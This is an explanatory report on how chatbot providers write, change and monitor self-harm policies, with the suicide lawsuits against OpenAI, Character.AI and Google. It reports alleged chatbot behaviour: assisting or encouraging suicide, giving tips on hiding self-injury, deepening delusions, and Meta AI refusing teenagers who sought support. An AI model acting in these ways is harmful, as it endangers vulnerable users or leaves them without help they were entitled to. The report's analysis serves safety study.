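# Self-harm content policies in deployed chatbots: how they are written, changed and monitored, and why a flagged risk may bring no intervention

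## What a chatbot provider controls, and the deaths that put it under scrutiny

A chatbot answers people's messages in ordinary language using a language model, a system that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a conversation. OpenAI runs ChatGPT, Anthropic runs Claude, Google runs Gemini, and Character.AI runs a service on which users talk with invented characters. People use these services for help with homework, code and recipes, and some also tell them that they want to die. Each company has to decide in advance which content to disallow, how the model should respond, how its systems will detect the danger, and whether a person will be told.

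Outsiders know about these choices mainly from the companies' own posts and from court filings by bereaved families and their lawyers since 2024, and both sides have a stake in the outcome.

### From message to reply

A provider can adjust several parts of the system separately. They appear below in the order a message reaches them, though this is slightly simplified because some parts work on a whole conversation rather than one message at a time.

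The first thing a provider controls is the account, which holds whatever the company knows or assumes about the user's age. In a post on protecting users' well-being, Anthropic says that everyone who opens a Claude account must affirm that they are 18 or over, and that it disables accounts it has confirmed belong to minors. OpenAI accepts teenagers, and a parent can link an account to a teenager's and change the settings on the teenager's account, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

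Next, a classifier may scan the message. This is a model, usually a small one, separate from the one that writes the replies. It scores how likely the text is to belong to a content category, which is a type of material the provider restricts or watches for, such as instructions for self-harm. The provider sets a threshold, and any score above it raises a flag. The categories can be broad. Anthropic's published protocol on suicide and self-harm covers fiction with suicide as a major theme and users who ask how to help somebody else. OpenAI runs classifiers on text, images and audio in real time, according to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025).

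The model then writes a reply, and its training has already shaped what it tends to write. Anthropic rewards its model during training for appropriate answers on these topics, and judges what is appropriate partly from people's feedback and partly from its own ideas about Claude's character. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and answer with empathy. A newer OpenAI method, safe completion, teaches the model to give what help it safely can and leave out the dangerous part, instead of refusing outright.

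Providers also give their trained models written instructions. Anthropic begins every chat on its website with a "system prompt", a standing text that includes guidance on sensitive conversations. OpenAI sets out its behaviour rules in the Model Spec. Since May 2026 the model behind ChatGPT may also receive a safety summary, a short factual note about something worrying in an earlier conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request that looks harmless in a new chat can mean something different in light of what the same person wrote before. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only where there is a serious safety concern.

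A classifier can also score the reply before the user sees it. OpenAI automatically blocks replies that its classifiers identify as contrary to the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and for people who have not logged in. The classifiers are meant to catch what the training misses, but both have failed at times. OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that safety training can become less effective as a conversation grows longer, and that its classifiers had let some content through because they underestimated its severity.

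The user sees a reply or a block, sometimes with an added message. ChatGPT refers people in the United States to the suicide and crisis line, 988, and people in the United Kingdom to Samaritans. On Claude's website, a banner appears with helplines from ThroughLine, which maintains a network of crisis services across more than 170 countries. ChatGPT may also suggest a break after a very long session.

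The flag is only a record. It changes nothing for the user unless the provider has set it to trigger an intervention, such as a banner, a blocked reply or an alert to a relative.

The last part is human review, in which trained staff read a flagged conversation and decide whether to act. In August 2025 OpenAI described such review only for users who seemed to be planning to harm others, and it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a route OpenAI has since added for self-harm. An adult can name a contact in advance. If automated systems detect a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person. Reviewers then look at the case, and if they share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a brief message that includes none of the chat.

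Suppose a student tells a chatbot that she can't see the point of going on. The classifier might score her message high enough to show her a helpline but too low for human review. She gets a sympathetic reply and a phone number, and the system stores a flag, but nobody at the company reads what she wrote. If she has written something similar on ten other days, whether anyone notices depends on whether the provider's systems track risk across conversations.

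### The clinical terms

Providers borrow their terms for self-harm risk from clinicians. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide, as when someone writes that they often think about ending their life. A person who has worked out how and when to do it has a plan. Intent is the resolve to act, as when someone writes that they have made up their mind to do it tonight. Clinicians treat these as rising levels of risk. Non-suicidal self-injury, which is separate from these levels, means deliberately hurting oneself without meaning to die, as when a teenager does it to relieve panic but wants to live.

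Anthropic's protocol has a rough counterpart to this scale. When a user or third party, rather than the automated detection, reports a safety concern about someone, Anthropic's staff draw on methods for judging the "specificity and imminency" of the risk. The risk is more specific if the person has a plan, and imminent if they intend to act that night.

### How many people write about suicide

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent.

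One of these figures counts people and the other counts messages. The count of people leaves out anyone who expressed suicidal thoughts alone or who only hinted. OpenAI had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI faces seven lawsuits alleging ChatGPT linked to suicides* (2025), so 0.15% comes to about 1.2 million people a week.

OpenAI calls the estimates initial and warns that they may change materially because the conversations are so rare. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe conversations that the system finds. OpenAI explains that when unsafe conversations are rare, a company that wants good recall has to accept many false positives (flags where there was no risk). It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test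 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

A prevalence estimate based on counts of flagged messages can change a good deal when only the classifier has changed. In a hypothetical sample of a million messages, 500 (0.05%) show ideation or intent. A classifier that catches 95% of them finds 475 and misses 25 (false negatives). If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,500 messages, it produces 9,995 false positives, and only about one flag in 22 is right. Lowering that error rate from 1% to 0.9% would remove roughly 1,000 flags, twice the number of real cases in the sample.

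The percentages are also based only on what people typed, so they exclude users who hid how they felt. They don't measure whether the chatbot made anyone better or worse. OpenAI notes that distress exists in every society and so will appear in any very large group of users.

In its May 2026 posts on Trusted Contact and on safety summaries, OpenAI calls these situations rare and gives no new percentage. Anthropic's post on well-being reports Claude's test scores but doesn't estimate how many Claude users write about suicide. The October 2025 figures, now more than a year old, are therefore still the ones to use, though OpenAI cautioned when it published them that later measurements might not be directly comparable.

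### The main reported cases

What plaintiffs say in these cases about a chatbot's part in a death is allegation.

- October 2024: Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the death by suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer III, who was 14. She alleges that the chatbot did not direct him to a helpline, according to Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*.
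- 26 August 2025: in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the death of their son Adam, 16, that April. They allege that ChatGPT assisted his suicide and, as Arshad reported, that OpenAI let the conversation run on although its systems had flagged 377 messages as self-harm content.
- 6 November 2025: seven suits against OpenAI followed on one day, which Tech Justice Law Project (2025), one of the groups behind them, announced. Four concern people who died by suicide: Zane Shamblin, 23, Amaurie Lacey, 17, Joshua Enneking, 26, and Joe Ceccanti, 48; the other three plaintiffs, Jacob Irwin, Hannah Madden and Allan Brooks, survived and allege psychological harm.
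- 4 March 2026: Joel Gavalas sued Google over the death of his son Jonathan, 36, alleging that Gemini drew him into escalating delusions, as O'Brien (2026) reported. Google replied that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*.
- 11 June 2026: Kristie Carrier sued OpenAI over the death of her daughter Alice, in Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026). She alleges that the design of the chatbot led to the suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*.
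- 13 and 14 October 2026: OpenAI faced 13 new complaints in two days, eight from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs, by the count of Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. One private suit concerns Mathias Habib, 15, who died by suicide in April 2026; his family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) allege that ChatGPT's safeguards are insufficient for users of his age.

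### What a lawsuit can establish about cause

A complaint sets out what the plaintiffs believe and hope to prove, but its wording can sound like a finding. The request to have eight of the suits against OpenAI managed together is in the file of the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In it, the lawyers used the same pleading formula for each of the five people who died, writing that they "died as the result of ChatGPT caused harms". On 3 February 2026 the judge, who by then had 12 suits before him, granted the request. He decided that the suits were complex and suitable for joint handling, but did not rule on why anyone died. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

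Character.AI and Google settled with families in January 2026, according to Engadget's *Gemini encouraged a man to commit suicide*. This also leaves open what caused the harm, because a settlement ends a case without a ruling on that question.

Litigation can still bring out facts that nobody outside the company could otherwise check. In the coordinated cases, the plaintiffs' lawyers expected to question at least 20 company employees under oath, along with 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and to obtain terabytes of electronic records. The testimony and records could show what a model wrote, what scores the classifiers gave, what thresholds were set and who knew about them. If a case goes to trial, a jury could also decide that a chatbot was a legal cause of one person's death. California courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct or product was more likely than not a substantial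 factor in the harm. It need not be the only factor, which suits these cases because suicide seldom has a single cause.

The state suits depend less on establishing what led to any particular death. Their main charge, as Bernard and Hendrix describe it, is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and a court could rule on much of that charge without deciding that question.

A court verdict cannot show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides overall. Roughly 1.2 million people a week write to one service about planning or intending suicide. Some of them will die by suicide whatever the model replies, so deaths among users do not by themselves show that the chatbot contributed. The cases that reach court are also not representative, because relatives have to find the transcripts and a lawyer willing to take the case, and nobody sues over a conversation that helped. To learn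 the overall effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not turn to a chatbot, or who received different kinds of reply, which a trial about one death does not do.

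## Deciding what counts as disallowed self-harm content

A provider can't train a model to withhold self-harm content, or build a classifier to detect it, until someone has defined that content in writing. This is difficult because a person in danger, a worried friend and a crime writer may all type much the same words. Companies also use the word "policy" for quite different kinds of rules, and people at risk can be worse off when a company confuses them.

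### Three meanings of "policy"

A policy can be a list of things users may not do, as in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). OpenAI's list has been in force since 20 November, and a user who breaks it may lose access to the service. The current version of Anthropic's took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms.

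"Policy" can also mean a list of things the model may not produce, as in Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*. Google is at fault when Gemini produces something on the list. Google concedes that this will sometimes happen because the model generates a new answer every time.

Finally, a policy can describe when a user needs care. Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm mostly does this, and a user whose message triggers the helpline banner has not broken any rule.

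Suppose a man types that he has decided to kill himself this weekend. The concern at this point is the state he is in, because he has asked for nothing a rule for users should forbid and the model hasn't produced anything yet. If he then asks how to do it, all three kinds of policy apply. Anthropic's rule for users bars his request, giving "soliciting methods" as an example. The model must not supply a method, and he needs help even more urgently than before.

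### The companies' wording side by side

OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for a free tool developers can use to score text and images, lists three categories of self-harm content: a general category, one for a speaker's intent and one for instructions.

The Meta wording below comes from the *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3, an older model that outside developers can run themselves, so it is a poor guide to the rules of Meta's own assistant. Character.AI's wording comes from its community guidelines, as ConductAtlas captured them in May 2026. MLCommons, an industry consortium, maintains a shared list of hazards so that testers can compare products from different companies. AI Alliance's *MLCommons Taxonomy of Hazards* summarizes each hazard class in one line.

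| Text | What it applies to | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies | Users | "promotion or facilitation" |
| OpenAI, self-harm | Any text or image | "promotes, encourages, or depicts" |
| OpenAI, self-harm/intent | The speaker's state | "engaging or intend to engage" |
| OpenAI, self-harm/instructions | Any text or image | "instructions or advice", or encouragement |
| Anthropic, usage policy | Users | "Promote, facilitate, or glamorize" |
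| Google, prohibited uses | Users | "Facilitates self-harm" |
| Google, Gemini guidelines | The model | "Instructions for suicide and other self-harm activities" |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Users of the model | "Self-harm or harm to others" |
| Character.AI, from ConductAtlas | Users | "Promotion, glorification, or encouragement" |
| MLCommons, from AI Alliance | Content in safety tests | "can lead individuals to harm themselves" |

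Most of these texts rely on two ideas, facilitating self-harm and promoting or glamorizing it. Facilitating self-harm means making it easier to carry out, most obviously by giving instructions. Promoting or glamorizing it means making it more attractive, which a poem can do without any practical detail. Google's one-line rule for users mentions only facilitation, so read literally, it doesn't cover such a poem. However, Google also tells Gemini not to produce anything that would "encourage or enable" dangerous activities.

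"Depicts" covers much more, because a depiction needn't approve of what it shows. OpenAI can use the broader word for a moderation category, where a flag is only a signal, but in a list of prohibited uses it would forbid a great deal of ordinary literature. "Excuses" is also risky. Moderation API, which sells moderation tools, describes self-harm content in its glossary as anything that "enables, encourages, or excuses" the act. Read strictly, that might cover a sympathetic reply telling a teenager that it makes sense to feel like hurting herself after a bad day.

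Microsoft's filtering service for developers defines self-harm content by topic. The class covers language related to physical actions intended to injure or kill oneself, whatever the writer's attitude to them, and the service then grades severity. This avoids having to decide whether a passage promotes self-harm, but it puts a prevention leaflet and a set of instructions in the same class, so only the severity grade can separate them.

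OpenAI, Google, Meta and MLCommons group eating disorders with suicide. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) did too, with one line against facilitating or concealing "any form of self-harm", including disordered eating. The current version has a separate line for eating disorders. A joint category is simpler, but a flag for self-harm intent could then mean that someone plans to die tonight, cuts herself to relieve panic or has stopped eating lunch. Clinicians would respond to these people quite differently.

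### How a category is drawn up

Anthropic says it relies on in-house expertise, outside partners, research-based frameworks, and observed and anticipated use. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the procedure for the company's moderation tool in more detail. OpenAI collects real messages with identifying details removed. It uses active learning, in which the model helps pick out the examples it would learn most from, and experts label them. Staff then generate artificial examples where more are needed, and the cycle repeats.

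A category therefore depends heavily on its labelled examples as well as its written definition, and the examples can make it clearer or vaguer than the definition suggests. On OpenAI's test data from September 2024, the classifier scored 0.841 for the general self-harm class, 0.826 for intent and 0.673 for instructions. The measure combines precision and recall across all possible thresholds, and a perfect score is 1. The low score for instructions is concerning because they are the content every provider most wants to stop. It may partly reflect how rare instructions were in the test data, since rarity lowers this kind of score.

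The definitions of the three OpenAI classes leave some gaps. Someone who writes that she often thinks about being dead has expressed ideation but hasn't promoted self-harm, asked for instructions or stated an intention. A man who writes that he survived an attempt last month is neither "engaging" in self-harm nor saying that he intends to. The classifier may well score both messages highly, because it learned from examples, but a developer who reads only the definitions can't be sure that it will.

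The same label can also mean different things. In the moderation tool, "self-harm/intent" describes a speaker. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses the same label for a set of tests in which automated graders check whether the model's reply contains anything disallowed. A percentage under that label could therefore be about users or about replies, depending on the document.

The addendum also shows how a company adds a category after release. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and then created new tests for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and for conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. It ran them on the model it had released to the public that August, before either test existed. The model gave acceptable replies in only 27% of the conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI had deliberately built the tests around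 cases its models got wrong, so this result doesn't show how often the model failed in ordinary use.

MLCommons' definition is so broad that much depends on who applies it. Its *Robust Assessment Standard* says the consortium chose Brainstorm Solutions, a company that grew out of a Stanford psychiatry lab, to judge responses in the suicide and self-harm class. Some state laws also leave room for interpretation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* points out that they use "suicidal ideation" without defining it, so developers can't be sure what they have to detect.

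### When distress counts as a breach

In August 2025 OpenAI's usage policies still prohibited people from using its tools to harm themselves or others, according to The Star's *AIs gave scarily specific self-harm advice to users expressing suicidal intent* (2025). Read literally, this meant that a person who asked ChatGPT for help in ending their life was violating the terms of service. The current wording, "promotion or facilitation", better describes someone who endangers others, but it doesn't exempt people who seek the means to harm themselves.

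The distinction matters because companies act against users who breach their policies. Google explains on its help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it notifies users when it confirms a violation, and that repeated violations may lead to restrictions on their use of its AI products or on their whole Google account. That is reasonable for a fraudster, but if Google did the same to someone who had told Gemini five nights in a row that he wanted to die, it would punish him for speaking, could lock him out of his email, and would teach him to keep quiet next time. Google's rule is about content that facilitates self-harm, so a disclosure shouldn't trigger a notice or restrictions, but that depends on reviewers and classifiers telling the two apart.

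Smaller developers could make the same mistake when they use another company's moderation tools. OpenAI calls the outputs of its moderation tool "violation flags", even in the category for speakers who express an intention to hurt themselves, and suggests "intervening with accounts that submit flagged content" as one use. It also warns that the scores are signals and shouldn't be used to block anything automatically. A developer who missed the warning and suspended every account with several flags would shut out the users most in need of help.

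Character.AI has a notice telling users that their message may not meet its guidelines and "wasn't sent", according to a ConductAtlas record (2026). The notice is general, and the record doesn't link it to self-harm. But even a notice this mild would give someone who saw it after finally admitting to suicidal thoughts good reason to think they had done something shameful.

The larger companies sometimes distinguish between content that calls for a safety response and a user breaking the rules. Anthropic tells users that a block doesn't by itself mean they have violated its policy. OpenAI's April 2026 post on community safety describes bans and police referrals for violence against others, but describes offering support to people at risk of harming themselves.

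A chatbot can also fail a user without producing anything forbidden. The reply "Sorry, I can't help" breaks no rule about output, but Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that Meta AI often gave this kind of answer to teenagers looking for healthy support, while harmful material got through. Meta later announced that its chatbots would stop discussing suicide and self-harm with teenagers and direct them to helplines, according to Northeast Herald's *Meta to block AI chatbots from talking about suicide with teenagers*. Such a topic ban is easy to state, but it also turns away a teenager who wants to talk about a friend's suicide.

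### Five hard cases

A novelist asks a chatbot for a scene in which the main character takes her own life. OpenAI's general self-harm class includes depictions, so it covers this scene, but an adult novelist breaks none of OpenAI's rules for users unless the scene promotes or facilitates suicide. (Exposing minors to graphic self-harm content is prohibited separately.) Google allows for artistic exceptions. Anthropic objects only if the scene glamorizes the death or gives instructions, though the scene may still bring up its helpline banner. The banner briefly irritates most novelists but may reach one who is writing about herself. The request is harder to handle if she wants the method to be accurate. Readers can follow instructions just as well in a story, so an exemption for fiction can't sensibly cover instructions. But a ban on all depiction would rule out help with an essay on *Romeo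 and Juliet*.

A father whose daughter died by suicide asks whether she would have been in pain. He isn't promoting or facilitating self-harm and hasn't expressed any intention to harm himself, so the providers' prohibitions don't cover his question. A class defined by topic, like Microsoft's, probably would. An honest answer may include facts about the method that a person choosing one would also want. A chatbot with a wide definition would refuse him at a terrible time, while one with a narrow definition would give him the facts and perhaps nothing else, although people bereaved by suicide are themselves at higher risk of it. Anthropic's detection could include him, since it covers "other moments when support resources" may help. His question seems best classified as permitted content from a user who may need care.

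A nurse and someone planning an overdose could ask a chatbot the same question about how much of a common medicine is dangerous, and the chatbot can't verify who is asking. The answer might count as advice on how to commit self-harm under OpenAI's definition. Google considers educational and scientific purposes, which helps only if the purpose is visible. Anthropic exempts general medical information from the extra conditions it sets for medical advice, but the same question from a suicidal user would be soliciting a method. Anthropic lets some professionals apply for adjusted safeguards, but the programmes it names are for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

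Refusing a nurse who asks for a drug's toxic dose generally does less harm than giving the figure to a person in crisis. The nurse can look it up in a drug reference, while the person in crisis may act on it. This favours defining disallowed content broadly when people ask a consumer chatbot for precise quantities. The argument is weaker when the person asking is a parent whose toddler has just swallowed some tablets and who can't wait.

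A woman thanks the chatbot for its company, mentions that she has found someone to take her dog, and asks for help with a letter telling her sister that she was never to blame for anything. Nothing in her message is disallowed, and a content category broad enough to cover it would also cover ordinary kindness. OpenAI's intent category requires that the speaker "expresses" an intention, which she hasn't done in words. Anthropic's phrase "various expressions of distress" could more easily include her message. A provider that flags every farewell will mostly flag people who are emigrating, in hospice care or ending a relationship, but one that waits for an explicit statement of intent will miss some people who are closer to acting than many who make one. Once there is reason to suspect that the letter is a suicide note, helping to write it could itself count as facilitation.

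A student might ask a chatbot how to hide fresh cuts on her arm from her flatmates. Anthropic's policy is the only one here that explicitly covers this request, because it bans "instructions for hiding them from others". OpenAI's instructions class covers how to commit the acts, not how to hide them afterwards. Her message fits the intent class better, because she is disclosing that she injures herself. The term "facilitation" could cover concealment. Character.AI's "promotion, glorification, or encouragement" doesn't obviously cover it, and in late 2024 the news site Futurism reported that bots on Character.AI had given tips on hiding self-injury.

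The reason to ban advice on hiding self-harm is that secrecy keeps away people who might help. A ban that is too broad also covers someone with ten-year-old scars who wants to wear short sleeves to a wedding. The ban is strange as a rule for users, because a student who asks how to hide her self-harm breaks it by revealing something the company would want to know. It makes more sense as a rule for the model, which should withhold the advice and turn the conversation to how she is doing.

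### Twenty-three kinds of presentation

Clinicians divide the same subject into many more categories. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of 718 conversations in which licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side. The conversations cover 23 presentations, or ways a person's trouble shows itself. Only five have names that match what providers list: suicidal ideation, suicide planning and preparation, the period after an attempt, non-suicidal self-injury, and eating disorders. These five account for 159 conversations. The other 18 include grief, loneliness, psychosis, uncontrolled anger, fear of death, spiritual crisis and masked distress. Two others, "behavioral drift" and "escalation pattern", suggest a change over time, which a classifier that reads one message at a time would struggle to detect.

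Rein and colleagues also labelled each conversation by stage, from contemplating harm through planning and acting to recovery, and by whether the distress was explicit or implicit. Distress was implicit in 165 of the 718 conversations, as it would be for the woman with the dog. The recovery stage had 164 conversations and would include the man who survived an attempt last month.

The test set's 23 categories are not in themselves a reason for a provider to run 23 classifiers. A test set needs variety, and this one includes 20 to 41 conversations of each kind by design, so the counts don't show how common each kind is among real users. A classifier needs labels that people can apply consistently, which is difficult when loneliness, existential despair and suicidal ideation often appear in the same message. An extra category is of little use unless the provider would act differently because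 of it. If grief and loneliness lead to the same reply and the same helpline, separating them mainly creates more chances for labeling errors. Planning and the aftermath of an attempt are better candidates for separate categories, because the person may need a different kind of help.

Even specialists working from written criteria don't always agree. When three clinicians judged whether chatbot replies had recognised the user's distress, they agreed about 75% of the time, the lowest rate for any of the seven qualities they assessed. Rein and colleagues traced the disagreement to the criteria, which left open whether a reply has to name the distress or can simply show understanding of it.

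## Deciding what the model says, and how those rules have changed

Once a provider has categorized a message, it still has to decide how the model should respond. The model can refuse, keep talking while withholding anything dangerous, or end the conversation. Much of the dispute over Adam Raine's death is about which of these OpenAI chose, and when. People arguing about it often conflate refusing to describe a method with refusing to talk about suicide at all, though the clinical reasons for the two are very different.

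### Refusing, staying or ending the conversation

There is a strong case for chatbots withholding information about suicide methods. Suicidal crises are often short, and many people who can't reach a lethal method during one don't find another, so prevention programmes work hard to limit access. A chatbot that won't explain a method adds delay. A flat refusal is also easy to train and test.

Refusing to discuss suicide at all is harder to defend. Clinicians learn to ask about it directly, and studies of people who were asked have generally found no increase in suicidal thoughts. Someone who admits for the first time that he wants to die and gets the reply "I can't answer that" may well conclude that the subject is shameful and not raise it again with anyone.

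Staying in the conversation is closer to what crisis counsellors do. They keep the caller talking, ask whether there is a plan, and work out how to get through the night and who could come over. A chatbot that stays can also repeat a referral, and a person who ignores a phone number at first may use it later. But keeping someone talking is the easiest part of a counsellor's job, and a counsellor also has training, a supervisor and some way of sending help. A sympathetic chatbot can end up agreeing that things are hopeless, and because it is available all night, it can take the place of people who might notice that something is wrong. Staying also makes conversations longer, and OpenAI has acknowledged that safety training can weaken in long conversations.

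The Raines' original suit asked for a tougher rule, under which ChatGPT would automatically end a conversation that turns to suicide or self-harm methods, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. If a model has started to reveal details, ending the conversation limits how much more it can reveal. It might also push the user to talk to a person. But it cuts the user off when the danger may be greatest, and they can open a new chat within seconds, where the model may know nothing of the earlier conversation. The rule would also cut off a worried mother asking what to lock away. When Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive chats in August 2025, it directed them not to use it if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

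On balance, the clinical reasons favour refusing to describe a method while continuing to talk with the person. This argument relies on analogy, because the research on asking about suicide concerns people questioned by interviewers and clinicians, and a chatbot's questions might have different effects.

### Safe completion

OpenAI's general technique for combining help with refusal is called safe completion. Under the older approach, a model learned to answer requests that looked harmless and refuse the rest. This required guessing the user's intent, which is nearly impossible when a nurse and a person in crisis type the same question. With safe completion, OpenAI judges the model's answer instead of the user's intent. Training penalizes disallowed material and rewards usefulness within that limit, so the model learns to look for a partial answer.

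OpenAI adopted safe completion as the refusal style in its Model Spec in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The effect is visible in the spec's worked examples, short sample exchanges printed under a rule to show right and wrong replies. In February 2025, the approved reply to a user who wanted quantities for a bomb was only an apology and a refusal, but by October it specified what the model wouldn't calculate.

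The approved reply to a user asking about suicide methods didn't change over the same period. It was already a partial answer, in which the model declined, expressed sympathy, gave helplines and offered to keep listening. For self-harm, "safe completion" was mostly a new name for an approach OpenAI had already written down.

The technique has a serious weakness in self-harm conversations, because a user can collect details across forty messages that each look harmless alone. A reply with nothing dangerous in it can also be the wrong one for someone who is about to act.

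### OpenAI's rules from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI ranks its rules by who can override them, and the names of the ranks have changed over time. "Rule", "Platform" and "Root" all mark instructions that neither developers nor users can override. Instructions marked "default" or "User" apply unless a developer or user changes them.

| Version | On encouraging or enabling self-harm | On staying in the conversation |
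|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse, for example "I can't answer that" | No instruction reported |
| May 2024 | "must not encourage or enable self-harm" (Rule) | "should not change or quit" (default) |
| February 2025 | Same sentence (Platform) | "should never change or quit" (User) |
| October 2025 | Same sentence, with indirect signals, delusions and mania added (Root) | Same words (User) |
| December 2025 | Existing principles continue; principles for under-18s added | No change listed |
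| August 2026 | No change listed | No change listed |

The 2022 text is the least well understood. It comes from guidelines for the human reviewers who helped train ChatGPT. *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) dates it to July of that year, some months before ChatGPT came out. The text applied to prompts that promote, encourage or depict self-harm, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*. That wording doesn't clearly cover every mention of suicidal feelings. A man who writes that he can't go on isn't obviously promoting or depicting self-harm, so a reviewer could have decided either for or against refusing him.

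OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave* describes the guidelines the company was publishing as "a portion" of the full set, the part on political and controversial topics. The entry for *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines* in data.org's library likewise calls it a snapshot of what OpenAI used in fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which a model learns how to behave. OpenAI may have had other instructions for responding to users in distress that it never released. It later said that from early 2023 it trained its models to respond with empathy. If so, flat refusal ended as a practice more than a year before the Model Spec appeared. OpenAI made that statement on the day the Raines sued, so it needs checking against training records.

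The first public draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) listed the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm under "information hazards", alongside chemical and nuclear weapons. By default, the model was also to give users "a space" to "feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support, and offer crisis resources suited to where they lived.

OpenAI also left a loophole in this draft by exempting "transformation" tasks, such as summarizing or analysing a text the user supplies, from all the rules printed above the exemption, including the self-harm ban. Read literally, the exemption meant that the model should never refuse to polish a suicide note as long as it added nothing significant.

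OpenAI's *Model Spec* of 12 February 2025 no longer had this gap. OpenAI now limited the exemption to what it called restricted or sensitive content, and moved self-harm under the heading "Take extra care in risky situations". The ban kept its wording and its top rank. OpenAI added that the model should let users know they are not alone, and should always advise those in imminent danger to seek immediate help. The section also included the worked example about methods, in which listing them counts as a violation.

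The passage on staying in the conversation was now much longer and appeared further down, in the guidance on mental health. OpenAI warned against judging users, diagnosing them, offering "unrealistic reassurances" and "normalizing harmful behavior". It gave three examples of bad replies to a user who admits to suicidal thoughts: giving a hotline and saying the model is not a therapist, insisting that life has much to offer, and changing the subject. Because this passage had only User rank, a company building a homework helper could still instruct the model to leave the topic and send the child to an adult.

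OpenAI's *Model Spec* of 27 October 2025 says the model should now take the same protective approach when the context strongly suggests a risk to someone's life, even if the person never mentions suicide. In one new example, a user reports losing a job and falling behind on rent, then asks where to buy an object that could be used for self-harm. The model violates the rule if it expresses sympathy and then names a shop. The woman from the previous section, who has found a home for her dog and wants help with a farewell letter, would be much more likely to get a protective response under this version than under earlier ones. OpenAI also added a top-ranked section on "real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model.

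Changes since then have mostly concerned teenagers. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025) introduced principles for under-18s and left the existing principles in place for everyone. In its note on the 18 August 2026 update, OpenAI mentioned relationships with teenagers, false premises, a new section on being clear about the model's limits, and some small edits, but did not mention self-harm.

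In the example replies to suicidal users that both 2025 versions approve, the model never asks whether the person has a plan or means to act soon. A crisis worker would ask early on. OpenAI may have wanted to keep a chatbot from collecting answers it couldn't act on, which is reasonable. But the model must press for immediate help when danger is imminent, and it often can't tell whether danger is imminent without asking.

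### Did OpenAI relax the rules to raise engagement?

In the *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their law firm Edelson PC on 22 October 2025, the Raines added a claim that OpenAI twice weakened its self-harm protections to keep users engaged. They allege that OpenAI dropped its refusal rule in May 2024, five days before it launched the model GPT-4o, and removed self-harm from its "disallowed content" in February 2025. Ostrovsky explained that the claim changes the theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages.

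The family's argument about May 2024 has merit. If the 2022 rule covered people who disclosed suicidal thoughts, OpenAI's published instructions changed from giving a one-line refusal to having an open-ended conversation. That let the model say much more about suicide, but no more about methods than before.

The date of the change is less certain. OpenAI wrote in the May draft that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", and that parts of it came from documents already used in training. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) likewise describes the draft as reflecting existing documentation. OpenAI published the instruction on 8 May, but that isn't necessarily when it changed its practice. GPT-4o can't have been trained on the new document in that form, but it may have been trained on an older internal one that contained the same instruction. In that case, OpenAI would have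 dropped the refusal rule earlier, and its removal would have less to do with the rush to launch GPT-4o.

The family's lawyers also describe continued engagement as the "primary directive" and the ban on encouraging self-harm as an afterthought. But OpenAI ranked the ban higher, as a rule that nobody could override, and made staying in the conversation a default.

A single reply can satisfy both instructions, since OpenAI published one that does, and counsellors manage it every day. Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, told Ostrovsky that the instructions contradict each other and that giving a computer contradictory rules is bound to cause problems. A milder version of his objection seems right, because OpenAI set no stopping point. When a user asks about methods for the tenth time, the model must still refuse and still not leave, and every extra exchange is another chance to make a mistake.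 Training also may not reproduce a written ranking, since a model rewarded for warmth in thousands of conversations and for firmness in a few hundred could easily learn warmth better.

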